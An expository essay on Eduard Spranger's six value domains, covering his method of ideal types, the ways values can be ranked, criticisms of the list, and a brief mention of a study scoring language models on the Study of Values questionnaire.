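# Spranger's six value domains and their use in ranking the values of people and language models

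## Spranger's book and the idea of ranking values

Eduard Spranger (1882–1963) was a German philosopher and theorist of education who held that human values fall into six basic domains, or areas of things that people can care about. He called them theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Very roughly, they concern truth, usefulness, beauty, other people, power, and the meaning of life as a whole. In 1931 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon turned the six domains into a questionnaire called the Study of Values. It produces a value ranking, which is an ordering of the domains for a person or a group. In 2026 researchers in Saudi Arabia produced value rankings for three language models.

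Spranger's book matters for understanding what the scores measure, though it isn't needed to add them up. The six domains are his, as is the idea that any one of them can organise a whole life.

### Spranger and the editions of *Lebensformen*

Spranger studied in Berlin, where Wilhelm Dilthey was among his teachers. Dilthey had argued that the study of human affairs has its own method, understanding, which is equal in standing to the causal explanation of the natural sciences. Spranger's psychology starts from this view. Heiland (1988) reports in *Eduard Spranger. Zur fünfundzwanzigsten Wiederkehr seines Todesjahres* that Spranger received his doctorate in 1905, held a chair of philosophy and education at Leipzig from 1911, and then worked in Berlin from 1920 to 1945 and in Tübingen from 1946 until he retired in 1952. Heiland considers him the leading educationist of the Weimar Republic.

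Spranger's record under National Socialism is disputed. He published articles siding with the regime in 1933 and 1938, with occasional reservations, but never joined the party, and in 1944 the Gestapo held him for about ten weeks after the attempt on Hitler's life. In *Eduard Spranger*, a volume co-edited by one of his pupils, Hinrichs, Porsche-Ludwig and Bellers (2013) call him an unbending opponent of Nazism from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the articles. The dispute does not settle whether his six domains are a good way to sort values.

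Two quite different German texts carry the title *Lebensformen* ("forms of life"), which causes some confusion about the book's date. The earlier one is an essay of about 110 pages, published in 1914 in a volume that friends and pupils of the philosopher Alois Riehl put together for his seventieth birthday. Spranger wrote it in a hurry. In a letter of 26 March 1914, published as *Eduard Spranger an Vaihinger* (2025), he said he had been working on it without a break because term left him no time for such work. The philosopher Otto Friedrich Bollnow, in *Eduard Spranger zum hundertsten Geburtstag* (1982), quotes Spranger's recollection that he conceived and finished the essay within fourteen days.

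Spranger spent the next seven years rewriting the work. The full book, *Lebensformen* (1921), runs to 403 pages but is labelled a second edition, "completely reworked and enlarged", which is presumably why so many references wrongly date it to 1914. Paul Pigors translated the fifth edition (1925), which had grown to 450 pages, into English as *Types of Men* (1928), published in Halle. Thomas Teo's entry *Spranger, Eduard* (2017), in an encyclopedia of personality psychology, says the translation follows the 1921 revision, but the translation's title page names the fifth edition.

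### Understanding a life from the whole

Spranger's new preface for the English edition is the shortest statement of his approach, which he knew American readers might find foreign. The psychology he opposed treats the mind as made up of simple elements, such as ideas, feelings, strivings and instincts, and tries to explain the higher achievements of mental life by adding these elements together or elaborating them.

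Spranger argues, roughly, that we cannot identify an activity by listing its mental elements, because ideas, feelings, instincts and acts of will all occur in scientific research, making a work of art, running a business and contemplating God. The activities differ in how these elements work together towards a particular achievement. Spranger calls this working together a structure and compares it with an organism, in which each cell's job depends on what it contributes to the body.

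For example, an auditor going through a ledger and an astronomer going through a night's readings both concentrate, compare, remember, and feel irritated by a figure that doesn't fit. Lists of their mental elements might look much the same. But the astronomer wants to know what is out there and the auditor wants to prevent the loss of money, and their irritation makes little sense without those purposes.

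The argument is good, but it shows only that elements alone do not classify activities. It does not show that a psychology of elements is useless, and Spranger did not quite say so. He granted that life has biological foundations and explained that he left them aside because other scientists had already studied them so thoroughly.

Spranger's approach came from Dilthey but was much more systematic. In Heiland's summary, Dilthey thought that mental life is expressed in the objects of a culture, and that another person can recover the meaning of those objects by reliving the mental life behind them. Spranger divided culture into six regions and matched each with a form of life, a way of being a person that gives access to that region. He held that all six are present in everyone, so a person with little feeling for art can still partly understand a painter.

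Some early critics objected that the book had abandoned experience for speculation. Spranger replied in the preface that psychological experience comes from the many people known to us through documents as well as from the laboratory, the clinic and people now alive, and that a psychologist who ignored the documents would learn only what his own culture happens to produce. This is a fair defense of his sources, but the preface offers no way to test whether he interpreted them correctly.

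### From a person to a type and back

The method has four steps, shown here with an invented person, Marta. She is a district nurse in her fifties who looks after people at home, worries about her rent, and goes to an evening class in geology.

1. *Isolate.* Out of everything Marta does and wants, pick a single value tendency, say her concern for other people, and look at it alone.
2. *Idealize.* Imagine that tendency in its pure form, in somebody whom it governs completely. This person studies only in order to help, earns only in order to help, and wants influence for no other reason. She is the social type, and she is not Marta.
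3. *Relate the type to the whole.* Put the other five tendencies back. Marta's care for her patients has to live alongside her rent and her rocks, and each of them changes the others.
4. *Individualize.* Add the circumstances that belong to one life at one time and place: the town, the training she had, the hospital that closed, the family she grew up in.

Spranger admits that the isolating and idealizing are artificial, and the two later steps are meant to compensate for this. The first half of the procedure produces an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture that nobody is supposed to match but that serves as a fixed reference for comparing real people. "Ideal" here means pure, not admirable, so the political type is as ideal as the social one.

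Spranger likened the procedure to Galileo's, which starts with the abstract, pure case and then adds concrete conditions one at a time. Geometry likewise starts with the straight line and the circle before moving on to complicated curves. He called the belief that people of these types can be found in real life "wholly erroneous", since we should no more expect to meet one than to find a perfect cube or a body falling in a vacuum.

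The comparison with Galileo somewhat overstates the precision of Spranger's method. A physicist can measure air resistance and calculate how far a real fall will depart from the ideal one. Spranger's third and fourth steps involve no quantities and depend on the interpreter's skill. The 1931 questionnaire introduced numbers, but it estimates the strength of each of the six values in a person directly, without constructing a type.

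According to both Bollnow and Heiland, Spranger also held that one of the six directions is dominant in every human being. This is compatible with the warning that no pure case exists, since a dominant direction need not be the only one present. This stronger claim is easy to confuse with the method, but the four steps do not establish it. They would work equally well on somebody in whom two directions were evenly matched, and a value ranking can allow for ties.

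Spranger himself raised the question of whether six types are enough. His translator, Pigors, had asked why there was no separate type for the pioneer, meaning the explorer or inventor whom Americans might expect to find. Spranger answered that the pioneer is a form of the political type, because the pioneer's attitude centres on a feeling of power over human and material obstacles. This answer is ingenious but slightly worrying, because if the political type is broad enough to include someone who conquers a wilderness, it is not obvious what sort of person would require a seventh type.

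The book was a great success in Germany, particularly with young people and their teachers. Bollnow had been one of those young people, but when he reread it for Spranger's centenary, he found long stretches of it a tiring game with possibilities, easy to see through once one knew the principle. Spranger had also come to have doubts, and wrote in a 1933 letter that he would now construct less and proceed more historically. He later decided that a theory of values was a poor place to start, and suspected that it had brought in nineteenth-century economics unnoticed. He never wrote the new version, and in 1948 he was still arranging his lectures by the six forms. Someone who uses the six domains to rank values today is therefore relying on values, the part of the theory that Spranger came to trust least.

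### Three orders that people call a ranking

"Ranking values" can mean ordering them by importance, by score or by worth. The order of importance is how much each domain counts in a person's life, and it shows in what she gives up for the sake of something else. The order of scores comes from adding up her answers to a questionnaire. The order of worth is an ethical claim that some domains deserve to stand above others, whatever anyone prefers.

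Marta has a different domain at the top of each ranking. In her life the social domain comes first. She has twice turned down a better-paid post because it would have taken her away from her patients, and she skips her geology class whenever one of them has a bad night. But on the evening she answers the Study of Values, she has just come from a class on volcanoes. On several questions she has to choose between an answer about knowledge and one about helping. She leans towards knowledge, and the theoretical domain finishes narrowly ahead of the social. When asked which domain is worth most, she says the religious. She thinks a life given to God is the best kind of life, and she is rather sorry that hers has not been one.

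Marta's habits, her scores and her belief about the religious domain are consistent with one another. Her scores are evidence of how she lives, though slightly misleading in this case. Her belief is about the domain itself rather than her habits or answers, so if it is right, it is also right for people who live quite differently.

Psychologists have also worried that scores may not reflect how important a value is to someone. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports that Milton Rokeach, who devised a rival survey, criticized the Study of Values for measuring attitudes rather than values, which he saw as standards with an "ought" in them. Rokeach asked people to rank values by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. This method asks about importance directly, but it still relies on people knowing what guides them, and Marta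 might get that wrong too on a different evening.

The philosopher Max Scheler's ranking of values is a clear example of an order of worth. He arranged values on four levels, which *VALCON* (2026), a paper on how consistently language models express values, summarises from lowest to highest as pleasure and pain, health and vitality, spiritual values such as beauty, and the holy. He was ranking values by their worth rather than by how much his contemporaries liked them, so a survey in which most people put comfort first would not have refuted him.

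Spranger described values and judged them in separate parts of his book. Gurevich (2015) writes in *Zigzags of understanding psychology* that Spranger's psychology describes and understands but does not lay down norms. The ethics comes afterwards and has its own chapter on the rank order of values. So when a study finds religious values at the top for some group, it has found an order of scores. Researchers would need evidence that the questionnaire works to conclude that these values matter most in those people's lives, and a moral argument, rather than more questionnaires, to conclude that they ought to.

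A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which includes answering questions. Given a question with two answers marked A and B, it returns a letter, which can be scored with the same key as a student's answer. Sufyan, Alshehri and colleagues (2026) scored three models this way in *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students*. They treat the results as patterned outputs, without assuming that a model believes anything. It is therefore easy to rank a model's scores, but much harder to determine whether anything like an order of importance lies behind the ranking.

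The main dates, from the book to the models, are these:

- **1921:** Spranger publishes the full *Lebensformen*, seven years after the first sketch.
- **1928:** Pigors's English translation of the fifth German edition appears as *Types of Men*.
- **1931:** Allport and Vernon publish the Study of Values.
- **2003:** Richard Kopelman, Janet Rovenpor and Mingwei Guan present a fourth edition of the questionnaire in *The Study of Values* (2003).
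- **2026:** Sufyan and colleagues compare three language models with 214 students at King Khalid University in Saudi Arabia.

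## Defining the six domains and telling them apart

Spranger classifies what people do by the value they are pursuing, so neither a job title nor an afternoon's behaviour is enough to place someone in a domain. Paleev (2017), in *Values of the economic man*, observes that we all take part in the economy, though only some people seem suited to it. The same is true of the other domains. Marta, the nurse with the evening class, studies rocks, which looks theoretical. But her interest would be aesthetic if she studied them for the colours of the minerals, and economic if she hoped to sell them.

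This suggests a test, which is to find a situation where two aims would lead to different choices and see which aim the person follows. The test sometimes fails because people misjudge themselves, or because some people care about both aims equally. Spranger uses a similar test, mostly to show that a person who looks economic actually has a different aim.

The six descriptions that follow are of pure types, which Spranger exaggerated on purpose.

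### Theoretical: truth

The theoretical type aims to know how things are, whether or not the knowledge is useful. Sidanius (1974), a psychologist who reviewed almost forty years of research on values, describes this type as critical, rational and analytical. Such a person looks for similarities and differences among things, and is more interested in their structure than in their beauty or usefulness.

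A person governed entirely by truth would treat the other five domains as things to learn about. In a cathedral he would want to know how the vault stays up. He would judge a proof by its steps, whatever its author's rank, and he might value his friends mainly for their objections. He would treat a religion as a set of claims about the world and ask whether they were true. These examples are inferred from the type's aim, but on money Spranger himself wrote that the theorist finds the economic, with its separate laws, uncanny. Bellmann (1999), in *Die Konstruktion des Ökonomischen bei Eduard Spranger und Theodor Litt*, takes this sentence as a motto for Spranger's personal distrust of economics. It may be that too, but it comes from the chapter on the theoretical type, so it describes the type at least as much as Spranger himself.

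Some people of this type collect observations, some build systems, and some do their best work criticizing other people's systems.

A person can be clever or have an academic career without being theoretical in Spranger's sense. Sidanius says the theoretical man would obviously become a teacher, scientist, doctor or philosopher, but a doctor might care more about patients or fees than about understanding disease. Knowing a great deal doesn't make someone theoretical either. Spranger thought an advanced economy demands more and more knowledge from people whose aims are entirely practical.

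### Economic: usefulness

Spranger's definition of "economic" is narrower than the everyday one in one way and wider in another. In his account, which Paleev follows closely, human beings depend on materials and forces that nature supplies in limited amounts. A good is useful to the extent that it can satisfy the needs of staying alive. Work on such goods is economic only if it brings in more than it uses up, even if the net gain takes generations to appear.

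Money is not part of this definition, so a farming household that never used money could be thoroughly economic. Sidanius defines the type by the accumulation of wealth and pictures a cigar-smoking American executive, who is one variety of economic person and something of a caricature.

Spranger also distinguishes the pleasant from the useful. By "pleasant" he means an effect that somebody enjoys at the moment, even if it does harm later, as with a third glass of wine. To call something useful, such as a visit to the dentist, a person must already know something about the conditions of life and look some way ahead.

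Spranger describes how the economic type treats the other five domains. Such a person asks how to apply each piece of knowledge and regards whatever he cannot apply as ballast. He arranges what he knows by the task it serves and doesn't care how the facts relate to one another. Spranger saw pragmatism as a philosophy of this attitude, at least in the blunt version that equates truth with biological usefulness. He found an educational program for it in Herbert Spencer, who began by ranking kinds of knowledge by how much they help the knower survive.

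The economic person regards beauty as a luxury, his term for anything in the other domains that has no direct use. He may destroy a landscape to get at what lies under it. He may also buy paintings, because a well-furnished house helps him show lenders and customers that he can afford more than he needs. Spranger explains some patrons of art this way and denies that they have any inner relation to the art.

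Other people matter to the economic type as producers, consumers and partners in exchange. The pure type is egoistic. Spranger says that giving up property for somebody else is always uneconomic, so a person who does it must have another motive. The economic person prizes honesty, thrift and reliability because they make someone safe to do business with.

The economic man's power is first of all power over nature. Wealth then gives him power over people, which he exercises mostly through competition, wanting to have more than others. He tends to see the state as a large trading company. He sees God as the lord of all riches and the giver of useful gifts, such as sun, rain and safe voyages, though Spranger adds that a herding people's god differs from that of farmers or miners. Spranger also thought that stock-exchange gamblers secretly worship whatever power runs the great lottery of the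 world.

The economic type has many varieties. The basic contrast is between people who mainly produce and people who mainly consume, though everybody does some of both. A consumer with very little to consume can become a saver who spends his whole life cutting his expenses. Spranger had seen educated people who lived alone wear themselves out this way, and he called it the saddest sort of asceticism unless the saving had some further purpose.

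He also separates foresight from prudence. Foresight is providing for permanent needs, which takes persistence, order and thrift. Prudence is finding the right means for whatever has just come up, which takes sharp judgement, presence of mind and inventiveness. Further differences come from the trade itself, the use of barter, money or credit, and scale, such as whether someone keeps one cow or two hundred.

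### Aesthetic: form and harmony

The aesthetic type values harmony and form, and enjoys each experience for its own sake as it happens. Sidanius considers it the type least like the theoretical and the economic. The aesthetic person keeps attending to a single impression, while the theoretical person moves on from it to find a law and the economic person moves on to get something done.

Spranger sharply contrasts the aesthetic domain with the economic one. He holds that the aesthetic has value as an experience but not as a useful thing, and that usefulness usually works against beauty. In his view, someone who seeks inner harmony should therefore stay out of the struggle for existence, because it will develop their powers in only one direction. Such a person still has to eat, however, and Spranger grants that a certain need for art becomes part of the ordinary economy once people have more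 than the bare necessities.

Sidanius says the aesthetic type is interested in other people as beautiful or exciting, but not in their welfare. Such a person could still be good company, and a loyal friend to people who continue to interest them. They would probably like the ceremonies of a state or church more than its regulations or doctrines, and prefer an elegant theory to a clumsy one that fit the facts slightly better.

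Spranger distinguishes "impressionists of life", who absorb every outer impression, from "expressionists", whose inner life colours everything they meet. In the fullest form of the type, the two tendencies are in balance, and the person shapes his own life from his experiences.

A person can have aesthetic values without making or owning art. A lorry driver who takes the longer road because of the light over the estuary is being aesthetic, even though he uses more diesel. Making or owning art also doesn't prove that someone has aesthetic values. A portrait painter who works for the fees is economic in that respect, and a patron with an impressive house may never look at his pictures.

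### Social: love of people

Love of other people governs Spranger's social type. Such a person may still hate parties, unlike a "social" person in the everyday sense. In Sidanius's summary, the social type prizes other people as ends in themselves and tends to be philanthropic, altruistic and self-sacrificing. This love may go to one person, to a family or to anyone who needs it.

The social type values the other domains only as far as they help people. A social person wants medical knowledge to help the sick and money to help the poor, and may find pure research or pure art rather cold. Unlike the economic type, the social type sees a customer as a person first and a buyer second.

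Courtesy is a poor way to tell the social type from the economic type, because business depends on it too. As an example of self-interested courtesy, Spranger quotes proposals made in Hamburg in April 1918 for reforming the German diplomatic service. According to these proposals, German foreign trade adapts to the wishes of other nations for its own benefit and to find a good permanent customer, without any wish to please. A shopkeeper who remembers your children's names may be of either type. If he still asks after them once you shop elsewhere, that is some evidence that he is the social type.

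Power is harder to tell apart from love, since both are relations to other people. In *Gedanken zur staatsbürgerlichen Erziehung* ("Thoughts on civic education"), a late work that Hinrichs and colleagues reprint in part, Spranger treats power and love as the two basic dimensions of living together. Power is the vertical dimension, with freedom at the top and dependence at the bottom. Love is the horizontal dimension, between people on the same level, and runs from living for oneself to living for others. He proposed using the family to show this to schoolchildren, because both dimensions are already present there. For example, a mother who sends a child to bed is exercising power, usually out of love.

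### Political: power in any field

Spranger's German chapter is titled "Der Machtmensch", the person of power, and the English translation's "political attitude" has misled readers. Sidanius correctly describes this type as someone who wants power for its own sake, in any field, and will probably become a leading figure in whatever occupation he takes up. A head chef, a bishop, the editor of a journal or the oldest sister in a large family can all be political in this sense. A town councillor who only wants to get the damp out of the council flats is social, even though she holds political office.

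In the essay on the "eternal Renaissance" that closes his collection *Kultur und Erziehung* ("Culture and education"), Spranger writes that the means of ruling are endlessly varied and that generals want to rule in a different way from scholars. He adds that the means a person chooses best show how he sees and values himself. Croner (1936) quotes this passage in *Główne kierunki współczesnej pedagogiki*.

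This also explains why the political type uses whichever of the other domains the people around him care about. Spranger observes that money has power because it motivates people, so it works only on those who already have an economic turn of mind. A man who wanted to rule a monastery would need to offer something else. The political type would presumably collect knowledge for an advantage over others, art for display and religious office for authority, and drop each of them wherever it gave him no influence.

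### Religious: the highest value

For Spranger, the religious person is someone whose whole mind is permanently set on "the highest and absolutely satisfying value experience". Everybody values many things, mostly separately, but the religious person looks for what would give them all meaning as a whole. According to Sidanius, this type's highest value is the unity of the cosmos and everything in it.

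Croner reports that in the essay on the eternal Renaissance Spranger uses "religious" so broadly that it means much the same as "metaphysical". Spranger says there that almost anything may become religion for a young person, and that work, art, science, friendship or the will to power may become religion for active adults if through it they come to feel what the world is about. Church membership is not part of the definition, so an atheist physicist could be religious in this sense and a regular churchgoer might not be.

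Spranger's main varieties of the religious type are two sorts of mystic. The immanent mystic finds the highest value within life, by taking an active part in it. Spranger's example is Goethe, and he says that for Goethe, turning towards another world was like staring at the blind spot of the eye. The transcendental mystic seeks union with a greater reality beyond life and death, and withdraws from ordinary pursuits to contemplate and meditate. Sidanius names Buddhism as the best example. Spranger thought that belief in a God beyond the world grows out of the experience of freely rising above nature, and that pantheism grows out of the experience of depending on it.

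An immanent mystic can meet the divine in any of the other five domains, through research, trade, art, friendship or government. A transcendental mystic sees these domains as distractions, and in the extreme case regards the visible world as mere appearance. Spranger places a dualistic type between the two, who lives in both worlds and has to find a way to accommodate each. He may, for instance, become sceptical of science and welcome gaps in knowledge because they leave room for faith. Or he may keep belief and knowledge separate, which Spranger calls double mental bookkeeping.

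### Cases on the border

Spranger classifies the pioneer as a political type, but whether that is right depends on the pioneer's motive. He has in mind someone with great vitality and self-control who enjoys the feeling of having overcome obstacles. One test is whether the person would be just as happy if the obstacle had never been there. A settler who wants the valley for its soil and would gladly have taken a train has an economic motive. A botanist who crosses the same mountains for the plants, and would be happy to receive them by post, has a theoretical one. Only a traveller who would be disappointed to go by train fits Spranger's description. He was right about this important kind of pioneer but generalized too quickly to the others.

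Spranger found sport harder to classify. He admits that it has almost become a separate region of culture, which might have its own typical attitude, but he declines to give it one because it lies where power and aesthetic play partly overlap. In his account, the fighting instincts have little use in peaceful industrial societies, and sport turns them into a form of play that the imagination governs. An athlete who breaks a record feels superior to others without having conquered anyone.

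One way to tell whether an athlete leans towards the political or the aesthetic domain is to ask whether she would prefer an ugly win or a beautiful defeat. A figure skater who is content with fourth place after the best performance of her life leans towards the aesthetic. Someone who runs on doctor's orders does it because it is useful, and so belongs to neither domain.

A philanthropist pays for a hospital, sits on its board and enjoys getting calls from ministers. Her enjoyment is weak evidence of her motive, because people can enjoy things that aren't their reason for acting. If another donor offers more money and a better plan on condition that she gives up her seat, her response shows whether she wants the patients helped or wants to be the one who helps them. If she steps down, even with regret, she is social. If she fights the plan but cannot say what is wrong with it, power was the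 stronger motive. If she gave the money because it reassured her bank, she belongs in the economic domain with the art patrons.

A scientist who works for profit is a simpler case. Her salary doesn't show which type she is, since everyone has to earn a living. Suppose she finds that a promising drug does not work and notices why, and the reason is interesting but has no commercial value. A theoretical person will keep investigating it in her own time, while an economic person will reasonably drop it. Spranger similarly says that someone who keeps a loss-making business going for a long time may have his reasons, but he no longer belongs to the economic type.

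A believer who seeks social standing is hard to classify, partly because the word "social" is misleading. Social standing has nothing to do with Spranger's social domain. If the believer wants people to defer to him, he wants power, and if he wants them to trust his shop, he wants customers. One test is whether he would keep his faith after moving from a town where everyone important belongs to the congregation to a city where nobody asks about religion. If he would lose it, his faith was probably a means to power or customers. If he would keep it, he may have been both religious and vain about his place in the front pew.

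Spranger describes a merchant who works hard to prosper because prosperity would be a visible sign of God's grace. The merchant appears to be a model of the economic type, but Spranger does not fully count him as one because he values grace more than economic gain.

### Why six

Spranger derives the list in two ways, one of which starts from culture. Hinrichs and colleagues match the types to six regions of culture. Science, art and the church belong more to the contemplative life, while the economy, the state and society belong more to the active life. For each region, there must be a disposition without which nobody would have created it.

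The other direction starts from single acts of the mind. Spranger separates acts a person could sensibly do alone from those that need somebody else. Economic acts are his clearest example of the first kind. Bellmann quotes him as saying that in principle no second self is necessary for them, and Robinson Crusoe can economise alone. Crusoe can also find things out, enjoy the view of the bay and wonder what his life is for, which makes four kinds of act. He cannot rule or love anyone until Friday arrives, so power and love are the two kinds that need another person, bringing the total to six.

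The derivation proves less than it appears to. The two lists agree because Spranger assumes, as Bellmann points out, that the structure of the mind corresponds to the structure of culture. If someone draws up one list with the other in mind, the two will match.

By an unstated rule, a seventh domain would need an aim that is neither one of the six nor a mixture of them. Education does not qualify because it passes on values from the other domains, so Spranger grants it only a "secondary" independence. Technical knowledge does not qualify either, because it is organised around a practical purpose, which makes it economic. An occupation can combine domains without adding a new one. A publisher, for example, brings art and science to market from many motives, though Spranger insists that the economic motive must ultimately be central. He put such combinations in a later chapter on complex types.

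The rule is reasonable, but its results depend on how broadly one reads the six aims. Spranger read power broadly enough to include explorers. A stricter reader might have made sport a separate domain, and Spranger nearly did. He also didn't think that six classes covered all human variety. In the preface to the English edition, he remarks that a Linnaeus of anthropology would need many more than twenty-four classes for the human body alone, let alone the soul. He used the six to make the most significant forms of personality understandable. Whether people's answers to a questionnaire also fall into six groups is a separate, statistical question.

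### Objections to the list

None of the six domains covers pleasure, though many people live largely for food, warmth, sex and sleep, and do not seem confused about it. Spranger left it out deliberately, because the types classify directions of mental life and he did not count bodily enjoyment as one. He puts a consumer who has plenty and produces nothing at the edge of the economic type. If this consumer gives his life of consumption some style, he is moving towards the aesthetic type. If he lives only for his body, his belly is his god, in Luther's phrase, and Spranger says he is no longer in a "mental" context at all.

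That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to describe a hedonist. One can still rank the six domains for such a person, but the ranking will leave out most of what he lives for. Shalom Schwartz's later list of values does include pleasure.

Spranger held that everyone has all six tendencies, so he could say that even a person who cares little about anything cares about some things more than others. That person's values can be ranked, but the ranking is not very informative.

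The Russian philosopher Pavel Gurevich challenges Spranger with a more troubling case, the "marketing orientation" described by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, in *Специфика характеров в системе духовных координат Эдуарда Шпрангера* (2015), an article on Spranger's characters. In Gurevich's retelling, people with this orientation treat themselves as goods for sale. They develop whatever qualities are in demand, such as honesty one year and aggression the next, and have no lasting character beneath those qualities, only an emptiness that the next role can fill.

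Spranger could call such people economic, since they value even their own virtues for their usefulness. He noticed something similar on the stock exchange, where he thought pure gamblers could only just be called a mental type. I think "economic" fits the conduct of people who treat their virtues this way better than it fits the people themselves. If demand shifted towards piety, they would become pious, and we would have to describe their values from scratch.

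Gurevich and Paleev both complain that people of directly opposite character turn up in the same domain. This is true, and the miser and the speculator, for example, are both economic types. But Spranger was sorting people by what they value, and each chapter includes varieties because the same aim takes very different forms in different people. Gurevich gives the example that Spranger credits the economic type with prudence and overlooks the risk-taker, but this is wrong. As Paleev's article shows, Spranger writes that no calculation covers the whole future, and that beyond what can be calculated the economic person needs *Wagemut* (daring), which draws on imagination or on a firm belief in luck.

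The complaint is still partly right. Knowing that someone's highest domain is economic does not tell you whether they are bold or timid, or whether they are generous with their time, so readers of value rankings should not infer such traits from them.

Spranger agrees with his critics that the social type, in its purest form, comes close to the religious type, because love that extends to everyone alike is already something like an attitude to the world as a whole. But his friend Georg Kerschensteiner, a school reformer, knew of strongly religious people with no deeper sympathy for other human beings. Kerschensteiner (1955) explains in *Die Seele des Erziehers und das Problem der Lehrerbildung* that such people feel driven to realise their religious value, and since they can realise it only in human beings, they turn to others without any affection for them. A missionary, for example, might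 cross a desert to save someone's soul without taking any interest in the person. To tell the two types apart, one may ask whether a helper cares about this person or about what this person could become part of. Some saints surely care about both, and in their case there is no border between the two types.

More fundamentally, Bellmann criticizes Spranger's definition of the economic domain. Spranger defines economic acts by a person's relation to a stock of goods, as if one person could run an economy alone, and leaves out the market and exchange. The definition therefore treats economic values as given in advance, although in a modern economy the market largely establishes them. Bellmann also objects that Spranger combines rules from different economic systems, such as "be thrifty" and "seek a return", and presents them as one eternal economic motive. A firm that seeks a return may have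 to borrow and spend in ways that a thrifty person would strongly disapprove of. Bellmann argues that Spranger's supposedly timeless type is based on a premodern household that produces what it needs.

Spranger's chapter partly answers this. He discusses merchants, competition, advertising, credit and bankers, some of them at length, and calls speculation an indispensable function of a modern economy. But he introduces them only after he has fixed the definition without them, as varieties or, in several cases, as symptoms of disease. Bellmann is right about that, and the economic domain is likely to fit modern business people only loosely.

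His remedy, the economist Lionel Robbins's definition, would not suit a ranking, however. Robbins defines economics as the study of behaviour as a relation between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. By this definition, writing philosophy has an economic aspect just as growing potatoes does, because both require giving up something else. Spranger partly concedes the point when he says that nothing is entirely without economic significance, and that even the loftiest speech tires the speaker and the audience. But if every choice is economic, the term no longer distinguishes some aims from others, and we cannot ask whether a person puts the economic domain above the aesthetic. Spranger's narrow definition is therefore better for ranking, though parts of it are out of date.

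For each domain, the table lists the aim, the everyday idea people most often mistake for it, and a question that usually distinguishes the two.

| Domain | Aim | Nearest confusion | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Truth for its own sake | Cleverness, or an academic job | Would she still want to know if the answer were no use to anyone? |
| Economic | Usefulness, with more coming in than going out | Love of money, or of pleasure | Would he carry on for years at a loss? |
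| Aesthetic | Form and harmony in experience | Making or owning art | Would she still look if it impressed nobody and earned nothing? |
| Social | The good of other people, as ends in themselves | Sociability, or social standing | Would he be glad if somebody else gave the help and got the thanks? |
| Political | Power in any field | Party politics | Would she be content with the same result if it came about without her? |
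| Religious | The highest and wholly satisfying value | Churchgoing | Does it give meaning to everything else he does, and would he keep to it if it cost him his standing? |

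## Whether some domains rank above others

Anyone who publishes a value ranking should say whether it is a description or a judgement, because some readers will take a high place for the religious domain as praise for the people who gave it. Spranger's own judgements are in the third part of *Lebensformen*, whose five chapters cover the ethical problem, the one-sided systems of ethics, collective and personal morality, the rank order of values, and the personal ideal. The chapter on rank order is by far the longest, at 29 of the 78 pages.

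None of Spranger's six types is the moral type, so knowing which domain matters most to a person doesn't tell us whether that person lives well. A scientist may report her results honestly or fake them, and a shopkeeper may or may not give fair weight.

### An ethics from each domain

Each of the six aims becomes an ethics if someone treats it as the only thing that makes conduct right. The rules below follow from Spranger's definitions of the aims, but the examples are not his.

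Under a purely theoretical ethics, people should follow the truth and act on consistent principles. A doctor who lived by it might tell a frightened patient the survival odds without being asked. Under a purely economic ethics, an act is right if it produces more than it uses up, and waste is the worst vice. This resembles utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, except that a utilitarian counts everybody's welfare and the pure economic type does not. Under an aesthetic ethics, people should give their lives a harmonious form, which could be a reason to drop a friend whose long illness had made time together gloomy.

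The social and political cases are weak in a different way, because neither can guide anyone without drawing on the other domains. Someone who loves other people must want something for them, such as food, knowledge or beauty, and love alone doesn't determine which. In an ethics of power, strength and self-command would be virtues, but they don't determine what the power should be used for.

Spranger derived two conflicting ethics from religion. A person following the expanding ethic finds the highest value by taking in more of life, while one following the limiting ethic finds it through renunciation. A violinist who becomes devout could follow the first by playing better and the second by selling the violin. Spranger thought a person's character matures by overcoming this contradiction.

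Spranger calls such systems one-sided because an ethics built on a single type leaves out the step in his method that relates the type to the whole person. It gives a real person, who has all six tendencies, a rule that would suit only an imaginary person with one.

This argument works only if each of the six tendencies is directed at something of real worth. People also tend to envy, and nobody thinks an ethics is one-sided for leaving envy out. Spranger believed that all six are directed at something of worth, but anyone who thinks that power, for example, has no worth of its own will not accept that an ethics without power is incomplete.

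Spranger applied the criticism to his own profession in a 1961 essay, which Roeßler (1963) quotes at length in *Kultur und Gewissen* ("Culture and conscience"). Spranger calls "science for the sake of science" an exaggeration of the nineteenth century. Knowledge has its own laws, he says, but it can be an end in itself only provisionally, because science is part of the larger work of shaping a culture. Hinrichs and colleagues find a similar thought behind his chapter on the person of power. They think an unspoken biblical question underlies it: what would it profit a man to gain the whole world and lose his soul?

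In the chapter on collective and personal morality, Spranger describes a society's morality as the rules its members expect each other to follow. A person's own conscience may demand more than these rules, or something different. Spranger's later statements give conscience the higher authority. In a 1960 speech, again quoted by Roeßler, he says that universities and others responsible for a culture must bring whatever they inherit before an ethical court. By this he means conscience, which he considers timeless because it comes from God, and explicitly not "the accidental present". On this view, the average ranking of a thousand students may show what their generation expects of people, but not that the generation is right.

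### The argument about the order of worth

The title of the fourth chapter, "Die Rangordnung der Werte" (the rank order of values), suggests a list of the six from bottom to top. Spranger's definitions support only part of such a list. They yield this argument, in which the third premise is an addition that the argument needs:

1. Religious value is the highest and wholly satisfying value that a person can experience.
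2. Economic value is usefulness, so economic goods have their value for the sake of something else, namely staying alive and whatever a person lives for.
3. Something that is valuable only for the sake of other things ranks below those things.
4. The theoretical, aesthetic, social and political aims are not defined as means to one another.
5. Therefore the religious domain ranks first, the economic domain ranks last, and the definitions leave the order of the other four open.

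There are 720 ways to order six domains. Fixing the first and last places leaves 24, so the argument rules out most orders but doesn't establish a single one for everybody.

The first premise is true by definition. If religious value just means the highest value, nobody can coherently rank something above it, but we still haven't learned what the highest value is. The premise therefore doesn't rank churchgoing above chemistry, since people can find religious value, in Spranger's wide sense, in either.

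The third premise is plausible for money, which would be worth very little if there were nothing to buy, but it is less convincing for bread. The philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, in *Ethics*, volume two, *Moral Values*, separates the height of a value from its strength. In his view, fulfilling a higher value earns more merit, but violating a lower, stronger one is a worse offence. It is no great achievement to refrain from starving someone, but starving him is much worse than failing to appreciate his poetry. So economic claims may often have to come first even if the economic domain ranks last in height.

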